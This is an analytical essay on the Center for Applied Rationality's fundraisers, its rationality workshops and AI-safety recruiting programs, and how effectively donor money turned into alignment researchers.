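# CFAR's fundraisers and whether AI safety donors should fund rationality training

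## What was CFAR, and what did donors pay for?

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a small nonprofit, based for most of its history in Berkeley, California, that teaches adults techniques for thinking and deciding better. Its main product has always been a residential workshop of four or five days. According to CFAR's December 2025 appeal, about 1,900 people have attended one of its longer programs. Much of what they practiced concerned ordinary problems, such as delayed plans, unproductive arguments, and jobs they should perhaps leave. But CFAR's donors mostly worried that advanced artificial intelligence might cause human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects (an "existential risk").

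The connection is through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had found that people struggled to think clearly about the subject and often dismissed it. According to a press account quoted in Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered in 2011 to address this. Salamon recalls that in 2008 perhaps twenty people worked on AI risk, and that their hours added up to about five full-time jobs.

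She and others ran trial "minicamps" in 2011 and 2012. The new charity formally dates from July 2011, when it was called the Feynman Foundation. It became the Center for Applied Rationality a year later, which is why CFAR gives 2012 as its founding date. The EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* page lists Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as the founders. MIRI had also been a rationality organization until CFAR split off, after which it left that work and most of the related community building to CFAR.

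The two groups were now legally separate and ran separate fundraisers, but they remained close. CFAR later recruited for MIRI, shared staff with it and sent it bills.

### The workshop

A standard ("mainline") workshop lasts about four and a half days and has some 25 guests and about a dozen staff and volunteers. In the later 2010s a place cost about $3,900, though some guests came on scholarships. CFAR kept the classes small, with a lot of work in pairs, and left long stretches for people to try the techniques on their own problems. Early on, guests write a "bugs list" of things in their lives that could go better, which they draw on for the rest of the workshop. CFAR describes the retreats as covering how to form accurate beliefs, handle disagreement, find motivation that doesn't rest on self-deception, and get things done.

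Two of the techniques spread well beyond the workshops, and they give a fair idea of the range.

A trigger-action plan, or TAP, ties a specific cue to a small, specific action. Someone who keeps forgetting to take medicine might decide, "When I put the kettle on in the morning, I will take the pill bottle down from the shelf." The cue has to be concrete enough that the person will notice it, and the action small enough to do on the spot. "I'll be better about my medicine" includes neither. The person learns the plan by rehearsing it a few times, in imagination or by walking to the kettle.

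Double crux is a procedure for two people who disagree. A belief is a "crux" for someone if learning that it was false would change their mind about the question in dispute. The two look for a belief that is a crux for both of them. Suppose two business partners disagree about moving to a cheaper office out of town. He opposes the move because he thinks their best engineer would quit over the commute. She agrees that losing the engineer would outweigh the savings, and he agrees that he has no other strong objection. They can then ask the engineer instead of arguing about offices in general. Often no such neat question exists, and then the procedure mostly helps each side find out what the other's view depends on.

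In a third, the "inner simulator", people picture a future event and notice how surprised they feel. Someone who has promised a report by Thursday imagines not having finished it by then. If that wouldn't surprise them at all, the promise was probably too optimistic.

None of this mentions AI, and neither did the mainline workshop's curriculum. A donor who cared only about AI risk and paid for mainline workshops was betting that they would reduce that risk indirectly. From 2015 on, CFAR also offered such donors a more direct way to address it.

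### The programs aimed at AI safety

CFAR first ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) from July 7 to 26, 2015, at MIRI's request. The program was for people who might go on to do technical research on alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems do what people intend. It lasted about three weeks, several times longer than a mainline workshop. CFAR ran it for MIRI again in 2016. In 2017 MIRI didn't need the program, so CFAR held a similar one on its own, called the AI Summer Fellows Program. In 2018 and 2019 the two organizations again ran MSFP together.

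Also in summer 2015, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with existential risk, recommended a $111,757 grant to CFAR for a specialized workshop for 45 promising AI students. Rice and Naik could not tell whether this workshop was MSFP or a separate event.

AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) was shorter and ran far more often. The first workshop was in February 2018, with seven more that year and many more in 2019. According to CFAR (2019), the program aimed to recruit and train programmers for technical alignment jobs, although it also admitted mathematicians, physicists and others with strong technical skills. Most of the staff were current or former employees of CFAR and MIRI. About half the curriculum was rationality material, and the other half dealt with the alignment problem: forecasting, competing views of where the technical difficulties lie, and possible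 lines of research. The teachers covered other approaches besides MIRI's, such as that of Paul Christiano, a researcher who proposed building up capable and trustworthy AI by having people solve hard tasks with the help of weaker AI assistants and then training the next system on the results.

CFAR spent about a third of its staff time on AIRCS from 2018 on. AIRCS and MSFP together brought the share of workshop output devoted to recruiting and training alignment researchers to about half over 2018 and 2019. CFAR's total number of workshop days hardly changed in this period, so the new programs largely displaced other workshops. The other half included mainlines, training for mentors and instructors, and a growing number of events in Europe, mostly in the Czech Republic.

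### Where the money came from

In the early years, workshop fees covered much of CFAR's costs. In its December 2013 fundraising appeal, CFAR offered to match donations up to $150,000 through the end of January. The last $50,000 of the match came from Matt Wage, who had vowed to give it only if others gave first. CFAR said that workshops brought in more cash than they cost and that the surplus helped pay for everything else. "You are not subsidizing workshop attendees," it told donors. Their money would keep the office open and pay for experiments, new curriculum and free programs such as SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically talented high school students.

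CFAR was a very small operation. Its five full-time employees each earned $3,500 a month before tax, and basic costs were roughly $40,000 a month. It still ended 2013 about $30,000 in the red, having borrowed to make payroll. The winter fundraiser seems to have reached its target, helped greatly by a few large gifts. One reader of LessWrong, the web forum where much of CFAR's audience gathered, announced a $40,000 donation in the comments.

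In 2014, CFAR ran nine workshops, which brought in about $435,000 and cost about $210,000 before staff time. That left about $225,000 toward basic operating costs of about $500,000, and donors had to cover most of the rest. They gave more slowly than before. The match that winter was smaller, at $120,000, and in late January 2015 a LessWrong post was titled *CFAR fundraiser far from filled; 4 days remaining*. When a reader asked whether the drop meant that people now thought less of CFAR, the reply was that donations come in unevenly and tend to arrive at the end. In its next appeal, in December 2015, CFAR said it had spent the year largely on streamlining its operations so that it could run more workshops.

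Institutional money changed the scale. The table lists the main grants through early 2020. The dates and amounts come from Rice and Naik, except those for the 2018 grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which come from CFAR's financial overview for 2018–2020.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $111,757 | Workshop for AI students |
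| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $304,000 | SPARC, over two years |
| July 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $1,035,000 | General support, over two years |
| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $340,000 | ESPR, a European camp like SPARC |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $560,000 | SPARC and related activities |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | General support, over two years |
| 2018 | BERI | about $1.1 million | General support, including $800,000 toward a venue |
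| April 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $150,000 | General support |
| August 2019 | Private donor | $150,000 | In place of a second Long-Term Future Fund grant |
| August 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $110,000 | General support |
| November 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $150,000 | General support |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $375,000 | Exit grant |

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the effective altruism movement (which tries to find the ways of helping that do the most good), is by far the largest donor here, with grants totaling about $3.6 million. A third of that went to the summer camps for teenagers, which were legally part of CFAR but had their own management and funding. The adult workshops and the organization behind them got about $2.4 million.

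CFAR still sought money from individual donors in December 2017, but for a different purpose than in 2013. It now wanted to hold only two mainline workshops in the coming year and about two dozen special programs, many of them about AI or existential risk. Special programs usually had to be free, because CFAR wanted to choose participants regardless of their ability to pay. The plan would cost about $1.2 million. CFAR expected a $400,000 institutional grant and only $60,000 in workshop profits, and asked individuals for the remaining $740,000. If they gave nothing, it would run nine mainline workshops, clear about $30,000 on each, and use the profits to pay for roughly eleven special programs. The marginal donation in 2017 therefore bought free places for people CFAR selected, which is close to the subsidy for attendees that CFAR had disclaimed in its 2013 appeal.

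CFAR reported raising $768,000 from individuals, its most successful fundraiser up to then. But AIRCS, which soon took up a third of staff time, wasn't on the December list of plans.

In 2018, CFAR took in about $2.2 million and spent about $2.6 million. Some 40% of the spending went to buying and renovating a permanent venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco, and about a quarter went to salaries. The venue was meant to save CFAR from having to find and rent a site for each event, and to let the same staff run more programs.

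CFAR held no winter fundraiser in 2018, after a controversy over how it had handled allegations of sexual harassment and manipulation against a member of its community. The Long-Term Future Fund made a grant the next spring partly to cover the resulting funding gap. Between January and the start of December 2019, CFAR received about $1.5 million. Grants made up 84% of that. Workshop revenue made up the other 16%, or about $240,000, which is what about sixty participants would pay at full price. In 2014, workshop revenue had equaled about half of CFAR's spending.

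CFAR estimated that its reserves would cover about 12 months of spending at roughly $115,000 a month. It usually aimed for 18 months. Only $650,000 of the $1.4 million it counted was cash. Another $575,000 was grants that CFAR expected to receive, and about $215,000 was money that MIRI owed it for AIRCS and MSFP, so MIRI's donors bore some of the cost of the AI programs. Open Philanthropy, which had given CFAR about $500,000 a year since 2016, had decided to stop its general support. Telleen-Lawton (2019), then CFAR's executive director, wrote in *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser* that uncertain long-term funding was making it hard to plan or promise anything. The drive raised $225,552, enough for about two months of spending. This beat its $200,000 target but fell far short of its $650,000 "stretch" goal.

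Salamon wrote in December 2025 that between 2012 and 2020 "a large majority of our donations came from AI risk donors". She said they gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, for other AI safety efforts, or because they thought it would help with AI risk in some other way. This is her recollection, not a tally, but she led CFAR for much of that period, and the list of grants fits her account fairly well. BERI, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all have existential risk among their main concerns, and Open Philanthropy files even its 2018 grant for SPARC under building capacity against global catastrophic risks.

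She said something similar about the fees. A significant part of workshop revenue came from effective altruists, including people worried about AI, who had heard that a workshop would make them better at doing good. They minded the price less because they counted it as a charitable expense. If she is right, the 16% in the 2019 accounts was not really independent income from people who simply wanted the training, and CFAR relied on the same small community for both customers and donations.

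CFAR suspended its workshops in 2020, when the pandemic ruled out large gatherings. It invited applications for workshops in Prague in the fall of 2022 and relaunched its workshops with a new approach in 2025.

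## How was better reasoning supposed to reduce the risk from AI?

At first CFAR left open which problems its graduates would work on. In December 2013 it said its long-term goal was to produce people who could deal with the world's major problems, "whatever the important problems turn out to be". It wanted a community of people who were competent, reasoned well and cared about doing good. Competence meant getting things done, such as following through on plans or running a business. Reasoning well ("epistemic rationality") meant forming fairly accurate beliefs, especially when data are scarce, when people have a motive to prefer one answer, or when the conventional wisdom is wrong. AI risk fitted that description, at least in the view of CFAR's founders, but a donor could equally have had poverty or pandemics in mind.

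A year later CFAR compared better thinking to a "saving throw", the dice roll that lets a character in a role-playing game escape harm. Humanity may face dangers nobody can yet describe, and CFAR thought improving thinking skill was among the strongest and most robust protections. It added that this wasn't because its current workshops were "all that great". Donors were largely paying for the chance that CFAR would learn to teach something better.

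But many other things are robustly useful too. One reader of the 2014 appeal, who campaigned for better voting systems, argued that those were also a saving throw and put their value at about $2 billion a year. The reader started with world output of $80 trillion and a 2% gain from better leadership in a good year, then discounted heavily for how rarely such years come and how loosely votes track voters' real interests. The estimate is very rough, as the reader admitted. An uncertain future is a reason to improve human decisions in general, but CFAR needed a further reason to do so through workshops.

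In 2015 CFAR set out to build a "minimum strategic product", a program that could sometimes improve people enough for them to start work on an important task that was short of talent. When it got the chance to run MSFP for MIRI, it dropped most of its other goals for the year, and it later offered the result as its proof. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, called the program a "resounding success". That was a lower bar than it sounds, because according to an explanation posted under the appeal, causing even one very talented person to become an alignment researcher, who otherwise would not have, clearly counted as a resounding success.

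CFAR also devised a measure of how strategically useful participants were before and after training, but found it too unwieldy and socially awkward to use regularly. CFAR still appealed to donors of every kind, saying it hardly mattered whether they feared existential risk, minded that a million people die every week, or were annoyed that no human had left low Earth orbit since 1972. It hoped to add about 1,000 alumni in 2016 and was looking for a sales manager.

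By the end of 2016 CFAR had a different plan. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon announced that CFAR cared especially about AI safety and would concentrate on the fairly small groups of people tackling existential risk. She argued that poor "collective epistemology", or how people form beliefs together, held the field back more than any shortage of people who endorsed AI safety or acted on it. She reasoned that building a safe AI was a research problem, and nobody yet had opinions that others could copy to solve it. CFAR would therefore spread thinking skills rather than its own views.

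It called this "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy. The score for a single forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given to an event and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Lower scores are better, so boosting a Brier score would mean forecasting less accurately, as a reader pointed out.

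In 2019 CFAR emphasized recruiting people for alignment research and improving norms for reasoning about existential risk. When its staff took questions that December in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, one topic they suggested was why they did so much recruiting and education for alignment research yet "wouldn’t be happy doing only that".

### Five premises and two routes

Taken together, the appeals depend on something like these premises:

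1. Poor reasoning limits progress on AI safety.
2. Teaching can improve people's reasoning.
3. A workshop of a few days, or at most a few weeks, is long enough to do it.
4. The people who attend are ones who can affect AI safety.
5. Afterward they do better work on AI safety, or they move into it from something else.

Much depends on the "or" in premise 5. If a workshop helps by making people think better (the training route), the argument needs all of the first four premises to hold, and the better thinking must then lead to better work. If any of these fails, the participants may still have had a useful week, but the donation will have done little or nothing to reduce the risk from AI.

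If a workshop helps by adding researchers (the recruitment route), the argument requires much less. A mathematician could spend four days with people who worry about AI, learn no technique, and change careers. This route could work even if premises 1 to 3 were all false. It depends on premise 4 and the career change in premise 5. It also assumes that the field can make good use of more people and that the mathematician was not about to join it anyway.

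CFAR usually offered both routes at once, and they do help each other, since recruits who reason well are more useful. But if, as Salamon argued in 2016, the field suffered more from poor collective reasoning than from a lack of people acting on AI safety, recruitment was less urgent. Yet little more than a year later, CFAR and MIRI launched AIRCS, which was largely a recruiting program. CFAR could answer that few of the people who endorse a cause can do original research on it. In 2015 it had suggested that people of the caliber it wanted might not exist yet.

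In CFAR's December 2025 appeal, Salamon described another purpose. She recalled working hard on the organization from 2012 to 2020, initially at Yudkowsky's suggestion, to give people working on AI risk a community where they would feel less alienated from their surroundings. CFAR needed the right guests and good company for this, and how much the classes taught hardly mattered.

### Did AI researchers need the help?

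In December 2016, a commenter asked CFAR whether people who know enough about AI to affect its safety are likely to reason badly, given that they have already mastered a hard subject. Another commenter replied that mastering a technical field mostly takes intelligence and curiosity, and said they had learned a great deal of mathematics themselves without ever asking where to aim their curiosity or how to learn faster. Researchers might also avoid unwelcome thoughts about their own work, since an AI researcher who accepts that AI is dangerous has to wonder whether to keep building it.

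The skeptic answered that people who study AI safety also have a motive, in their case to believe the danger is real, because otherwise they would be working on a non-problem. This is a fair point, but it doesn't weaken premise 1, since if both groups have reasons to fool themselves, both could use training. It is more awkward for CFAR's staff, who shared one of those motives and were offering to teach others to notice them.

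The same discussion included a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was known for work on the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long projects take. He once led a team writing a textbook on judgment and decision-making, and its members privately estimated that they would finish in around two years. Then one of them recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that none had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway, and the book took another eight years.

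The commenter who told the story meant it as evidence that experts don't apply what they know. Another concluded that teachers of rationality can't improve anyone's rationality, which would make premise 2 false. A third pointed out that this goes too far, because knowing about the fallacy might make people less prone to it without making them immune. It is harder to answer the further remark that if CFAR could reliably reduce the planning fallacy, it could make a fortune teaching software companies. CFAR did run a small training for one company in 2015, but only at cost.

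One reader challenged premise 4 more bluntly. According to the statement that Salamon linked in *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)*, CFAR trained a small number of people it thought were unusually well placed to help the world. The reader asked for evidence that they were better placed than equally intelligent people from rich countries. In a related discussion, a defender of CFAR named two alumni, the physicist Max Tegmark and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who had attended workshops and then helped to found the Future of Life Institute. Their attendance shows that some well-placed people came, but not how well placed the typical participant was.

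### Would the money have done more elsewhere?

In 2013 a reader told CFAR that it would be a nice thing to fund once GiveWell, which recommends effective charities, and the Centre for Effective Altruism were financially secure. Another commenter defended CFAR with a toy model. In it, a donation to a direct charity helps *n* people. The same donation to CFAR turns two careless donors into careful ones, who each give that amount to the direct charity and together help 2*n* people. By this reasoning, funding CFAR helps more people if each donation produces more than one such donor, but the commenter just assumed the figure of two.

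A third commenter objected that effective altruism groups were also multiplying donors. By the commenter's figures, GiveWell was more than doubling both its donors and the money it moved every year. CFAR therefore had to do better than another organization that multiplied donors, which is a much higher bar than doing better than a direct charity. The commenter still thought CFAR had some value as research and development, more than it had through what its workshops taught at the time.

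The defender also argued that neither GiveWell nor the Centre for Effective Altruism was trying to train people to spot new, nonobvious problems in areas where untrained minds tend to go wrong. This argument applies better to AI risk. For a donor who accepts that such training is possible, these groups are not close substitutes for CFAR.

Donors who already cared about AI had the more obvious option of paying for alignment research directly. In December 2016 someone who planned to give to MIRI asked whether CFAR's forthcoming posts might persuade them to switch. Salamon called both organizations "very good buys" and said that ideally each would get some donations, but she expected the case for MIRI to be somewhat more straightforward. The five premises explain why, since money for MIRI only has to pay for useful research, while money for CFAR has to produce people who then do it.

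### Was the aim to win people over to MIRI's views?

Another reader of the 2014 appeal wondered why CFAR taught people who were already fairly rational. The reader thought much of the world's irrationality came from people who had never encountered the basics or lacked the money and time to use them, and said that if CFAR really wanted to spread the worldview that leads people to take MIRI seriously, it "ought to come out and say that".

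A defender answered the first point by comparing rationality training to the Alexander Technique, a method of training posture and movement. Schools tried the technique on children in the 1940s, with modest results. It survived mainly among performers and people with painful movement problems, who had the most to gain. The defender argued that CFAR should likewise teach people who think for a living. The critic replied that CFAR should then be pitching to academics and policymakers. The defender said that current academics and likely future ones did attend.

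The defender responded to the suspicion about MIRI by arguing that teaching people to think well is better than persuading them, because you learn something if they end up disagreeing with you. The critic hoped CFAR had this attitude but asked what evidence there was that it did.

Suppose a participant thinks hard for four days and concludes that AI risk is overblown. On the training route that may be a success, and possibly a useful warning, but a program judged by its number of recruits has lost one. Donors who pay for recruits therefore give CFAR a reason to prefer one conclusion, however fair-minded its teachers are.

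### The dispute over cause neutrality

CFAR had presented itself as "cause-neutral", teaching people to reason without steering them toward a particular problem. After the 2016 announcement, several people told Salamon that they, too, thought AI safety was incredibly important, and that CFAR should stay neutral for that very reason, because an explicit focus on AI might put off the more varied people it could otherwise attract. For example, one alum who had enjoyed a workshop that May said they had been willing to go partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be".

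In *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, Salamon (2016) replied by splitting neutrality into parts, some of which CFAR would keep. Salamon wrote that CFAR could give students all the information they would want from their own point of view, even if its staff thought some of it misleading. It could also introduce them to skilled thinkers, whatever those thinkers' views. And it should do nothing that "would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known". This last rule is a test for manipulation. Staff would break it, for example, by seating every doubter next to a persuasive colleague if the tactic depended on the doubters not noticing.

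Salamon wrote, however, that CFAR was too small to serve every use of rationality evenly. It would look for people who could train with CFAR and who were likely to improve AI safety if they had more rationality skills.

She also thought she had "goofed this up" with Valentine Smith and Julia Galef, who had joined in 2012 intending to create a cause-neutral organization. She attributed this to poor planning, not deviousness. A few days later, in the debate archived by Zolayvar (2016) in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, she suggested describing the new position as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" and asked for help in saying it more clearly.

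The most detailed objection came from a lawyer who had attended one of the first minicamps in 2011. The lawyer argued that if CFAR officially ranked AI first, and its staff mostly worked and socialized with people who agreed, they would be tempted to discover and teach only methods of reasoning that supported the ranking. Even perfectly honest staff would learn only from people who thought alike. The lawyer also argued that the risk from AI is harder to track than global temperature or the number of nuclear warheads, so hardly anyone can tell whether it has gone down or whether a new technique helped. The lawyer supported seminars for AI researchers but objected to raising AI's share of CFAR's work from about half to all of it, which might yield four such seminars a quarter instead of two.

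A defender thought this undercounted the benefits. People at a program can more easily make plans that rely on one another when they all know that everyone there is committed to AI safety than when the organization stays vague about its purpose. Dropping neutrality might also persuade others to take the cause more seriously. Both are advantages, but neither addresses the worry that CFAR would develop biased methods. The lawyer expected to stop making modest annual donations. Another donor, who had long suspected CFAR of favoring certain causes, now refused to give "even 1 cent", and a third said they would keep giving.

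The change was smaller than the lawyer feared. Salamon said that CFAR would keep running its general workshops and put about as much work into developing them as before, partly because she valued an independent rationality community and partly because CFAR still needed the fees.

One reader proposed leaving CFAR as it was and starting a new organization for reasoning about AI, much as Open Philanthropy had split off from GiveWell. This would have answered the lawyer's objection and kept the alum who was wary of MIRI. Salamon guessed that there wasn't enough money or staff to run a good rationality organization alongside one focused on AI. The reader replied that there would be enough of both within a few years, and that splitting early might be easier. CFAR was planning a small spin-off, Convergence, in which Galef would arrange double crux conversations between effective altruists and people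 in technology and academia. It would take no position on AI. The reader welcomed it but thought it too specialized to take CFAR's place.

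## Did the workshops produce AI safety researchers?

Some CFAR workshop participants went on to become AI safety researchers, and several of them say that CFAR helped. It is much harder to tell how many would have done so without CFAR. CFAR surveyed its alumni, interviewed some of them and tallied their career outcomes. But the one randomized trial it has described was small, and the results it reported were about personality, not careers.

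### Did people change after a workshop?

*2015 Longitudinal Study*, by CFAR research associate Dan Keys, compared the survey answers people gave shortly before a workshop, held between February 2014 and April 2015, with their answers about a year later. Of the 196 people who filled in the first survey, 135 (69%) took the second. Keys expressed each change as an effect size, *d*, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores before the workshop. If *d* is 0.3, the average person's later score would have been at about the 62nd percentile of the scores before the workshop.

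The largest change (0.45) was in how people said they approached projects, for example whether they planned for obstacles. They also felt more often that their emotions helped them (0.41), were more satisfied with their work (0.36), and felt less stuck in life (0.31). Conscientiousness rose by 0.24 and happiness by 0.19. Income and working hours didn't change.

The results on reasoning are the most relevant to the argument about AI, and they were inconclusive. Keys tested four kinds of error. On three of them, participants showed no measurable bias to begin with, so the study could hardly have detected an improvement. The fourth test was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, although it can seem to depend on whether Anne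 is married. If she is, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Of those who got the puzzle before their workshop, 34% solved it, compared with 43% of those who got it afterward. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The study therefore provides little evidence about premise 2, that teaching can improve people's reasoning, and Keys noted that it did not focus on the accuracy of people's beliefs or their impact on the world.

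The study also had no control group. Randomizing would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year, which Keys thought too expensive. Instead he made some decent checks for other explanations of the changes. Conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 a year at the attendees' age. People who took the second survey later had not improved more than those who took it sooner. For two of the workshops, CFAR kept following up until 88% of people had answered, and the average effect matched that of the whole sample.

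He had less evidence on whether people sign up at a low point in their lives and then recover on their own. He asked CFAR's staff, and five of them sent conflicting guesses.

Satisfaction with romantic life rose mainly because more people were in a relationship (67%, up from 58%), which could happen to people in their twenties without any workshop. Keys had less confidence in the answers about planning for obstacles and about helpful emotions, because the workshops teach people that these are good things to report. The study's two largest effects involve those answers.

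Keys reported that the 2012 randomized trial found significant gains on brief measures of emotional stability and of self-efficacy, meaning confidence in one's ability to handle problems. He warned that a small sample and many outcomes make false positives more likely. The 2015 study again found gains on both, of 0.13 and 0.16, which makes the gains more credible. CFAR was slow to publish its early findings. When a reader asked about a write-up in the comments on *CFAR fundraiser far from filled; 4 days remaining*, CFAR replied that it was "a bit embarrassed" not to have done one.

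Comparing alumni with everyone else can mislead, as one of Keys's smaller results shows. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers, CFAR alumni scored higher than others on "growth mindset", the belief that one can change and improve. But Keys found no significant change in growth mindset after a workshop, and people who were about to attend already scored higher than the 2013 alumni. It looks as if workshops attract people with a growth mindset more than they produce them. The same could be true of people who care about AI safety.

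### Which alumni went into AI safety?

For a set of case studies, CFAR (2017) asked alumni working on existential risk to guess what they would have done without CFAR. Patrick LaVictoire, a research fellow at MIRI, thought CFAR had raised his chance of working there from about 30% to about 60%, though he didn't expect this estimate to be well calibrated. Jessica Taylor, who led one of MIRI's two research agendas, had been planning to do machine learning research at Google. She used her workshop in January 2015 to think about her career and decided on MIRI. She guessed that she would probably have joined MIRI later anyway, with a 10% to 50% chance that she wouldn't have joined at all.

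Scott Garrabrant was a graduate student in mathematics and had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems when he attended MSFP in 2015. Afterward he finished his doctorate in five months and joined MIRI that December. He guessed that without the program he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken an academic job instead. The program seems mainly to have sped up his arrival, which was still valuable because he became the main author of what MIRI's director, Nate Soares, considered its most important result in five years.

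The case studies also contain the closest thing to a figure for how much CFAR's training contributed to research. Soares estimated that 5–10% of MIRI's research output came from personal effectiveness his staff had gained from CFAR. MIRI had six research fellows, so this is roughly the work of 0.3 to 0.6 of a person. The estimate is one manager's impression, from an organization close to CFAR, but it at least concerns research rather than how people feel about their lives.

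The most consequential case may be the Future of Life Institute, four of whose five founders were CFAR alumni. Its January 2015 conference brought leading AI researchers together with people working on safety, and led to a $10 million research grant from Elon Musk. Max Tegmark, one of the founders, called CFAR "instrumental" in the institute's birth, but the connection was indirect. Another founder, Victoria Krakovna, attended a trial workshop in 2011, made friends there from Boston, and later moved into a group house with some of them, where she met Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn. She guessed that without support from the wider rationality community, the institute probably wouldn't have taken the form it did. Some of the credit therefore belongs to that community, and some to Tegmark and Tallinn, who had already worked together on a conference in 2011.

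CFAR picked these people because they were doing relevant work. Their stories show how a workshop can change a career, but a donor also needs to know how often that happens.

The 2017 impact report comes closer to an answer. CFAR had 894 alumni in June 2017 and counted 159 of them (18%) as having an "increase in expected impact". Staff read survey answers and counted people only if they judged that the person was on a high-impact path, that it was substantially better than their old one, and that CFAR had played a significant role in the change. Future work could count if the person was taking concrete steps toward it, and so could donations of $5,000 or more.

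Most of the 159 were not AI safety researchers. Fifteen had worked at MIRI or collaborated with it, and 19 had worked with other organizations concerned with AI or effective altruism. Another 28 had taken steps toward technical safety work but had no job or track record in it. Donors were the largest category, with 32 people. Thirteen had worked for CFAR or the summer camps. About half of all alumni did not answer the survey, so CFAR may have missed some people.

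CFAR then rated each person's increase in impact on a scale from 0.1 to 10. It found that this helped only a little, because impact seemed to vary by more than the scale's hundredfold range. If someone who founded a nonprofit deserves an 80 or a 200, they can outweigh dozens of others, and CFAR had no good way to choose between such numbers.

On this scale, participants in the special AI programs gained about 3.3 times as much as participants in mainlines. This is the average of 3.7, the result if every program a person attended gets full credit for the increase, and 2.9, the result if only the first program gets credit. But the AI programs admitted people who were already interested in AI safety and who might have scored higher without attending any program.

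The most careful part of the report is a set of interviews. CFAR asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for interviews and completed profiles of 22. Two others declined or didn't reply, and CFAR left out the remaining five because it didn't seem to have affected their paths much. The interviewers asked what "counterfactual you" would be doing now. This was clever, because alumni who wanted to be agreeable would naturally say they'd be doing valuable things anyway, rather than flatter CFAR.

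Twelve of the 22 worked on AI safety, nine of them on technical research. All twelve had known about the issue before they came, and for eight it was already a major focus. Staff had also identified most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived. So CFAR's best cases were mostly people who already took AI risk seriously and then acted on it sooner, or more decisively, than they might have otherwise.

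The last counts of AIRCS alumni who went into AI safety work date from 2019. In August, CFAR (2019) reported that eight alumni had found new full-time jobs in AI safety since the program began, and that roughly half said the workshops had played a substantial role. By December the count was twelve, now including internships, and CFAR judged that AIRCS had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine. MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates. Three of the twelve later left the field, two after internships and one after a full-time job. The share credited to AIRCS rose from about half in August to three quarters in December, but a "non-trivial" role is a lower bar than a "substantial" one.

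CFAR also looked at the field as a whole, counting 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended some sort of workshop, and workshops had played a non-trivial role in the careers of at least 15 of the 66.

### How many would have done it anyway?

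The figure of 38 out of 66 is weak evidence of what CFAR caused, because people who worried about AI were likely to hear about CFAR, and CFAR chose those it thought promising. In up to 23 of the 38 cases, CFAR didn't claim to have made a difference.

The smaller figures, 15 and nine, depend on judgments about what would otherwise have happened. Neither CFAR nor its participants could judge this well, and CFAR conceded that "it's hard to confidently estimate counterfactuals". CFAR also pointed out that its 2017 interviews would probably have missed anyone whom a workshop had drawn away from more useful work, because it interviewed only the highest-impact alumni.

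If "non-trivial" means that each of the nine AIRCS careers had a 10% chance of not happening without AIRCS, the program produced an expected 0.9 extra researchers (9 × 0.1). At 30% the figure is 2.7, and at 50% it is 4.5. This range is reasonable, since LaVictoire guessed 30 percentage points and Taylor guessed between 10% and 50%. But CFAR chose to publish those two cases as success stories, so 50% is probably too high for the average.

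CFAR's published spending gives a rough cost for each. It spent about $2.6 million in 2018, or about $1.56 million without the 40% that went to the venue. If it spent $115,000 in every month of 2019, as it estimated at the end of that year, its total for the year was $1.38 million. AIRCS took about a third of staff time. If it also accounted for a third of this spending, it cost about $980,000 over the two years.

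| Chance that AIRCS caused each career | Extra researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | about $1.1 million |
| 30% | 2.7 | about $360,000 |
| 50% | 4.5 | about $220,000 |

These figures could be too low or too high. They leave out MIRI's spending on its own staff for AIRCS. Charging AIRCS for a third of the venue would raise them by about a third. If all three people who left were among the nine, only six careers remain and the cost per career rises by half. On the other hand, CFAR expected more alumni to enter the field a couple of years later, as had happened with earlier programs. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of people becoming better researchers and of MIRI getting to know people before hiring them. CFAR guessed that effects other than career changes made up about half of its total impact, but admitted that the evidence for them was less clear.

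Soares told CFAR that if MIRI hadn't hired a given recruit between 2013 and 2016, it usually wouldn't have hired someone else instead, because it was short of suitable people. If the same was true in 2018 and 2019, the estimate needs no further discount for replacement hires.

### What did CFAR promise to measure?

Donors had asked for this kind of evidence for years, and CFAR kept promising it. In 2015, CFAR built a measure of participants' strategic usefulness, then found it too awkward to use. Its first two goals for that year were to create the measure and to track it, so CFAR could say that it had met both. It never checked whether it had met the fourth and fifth goals, though it told donors that it should check and would.

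Open Philanthropy's *Metrics and Milestones* lists CFAR's commitments for the 2016 grant, which included publishing its metrics within a year, along with an explicit model of its mission and "concrete targets". CFAR published the case studies in January 2017 and the impact report, slightly late, in the second half of that year. In the report, CFAR explained its methods at length and was frank about their limits, but it set no target that a donor could later hold it to.

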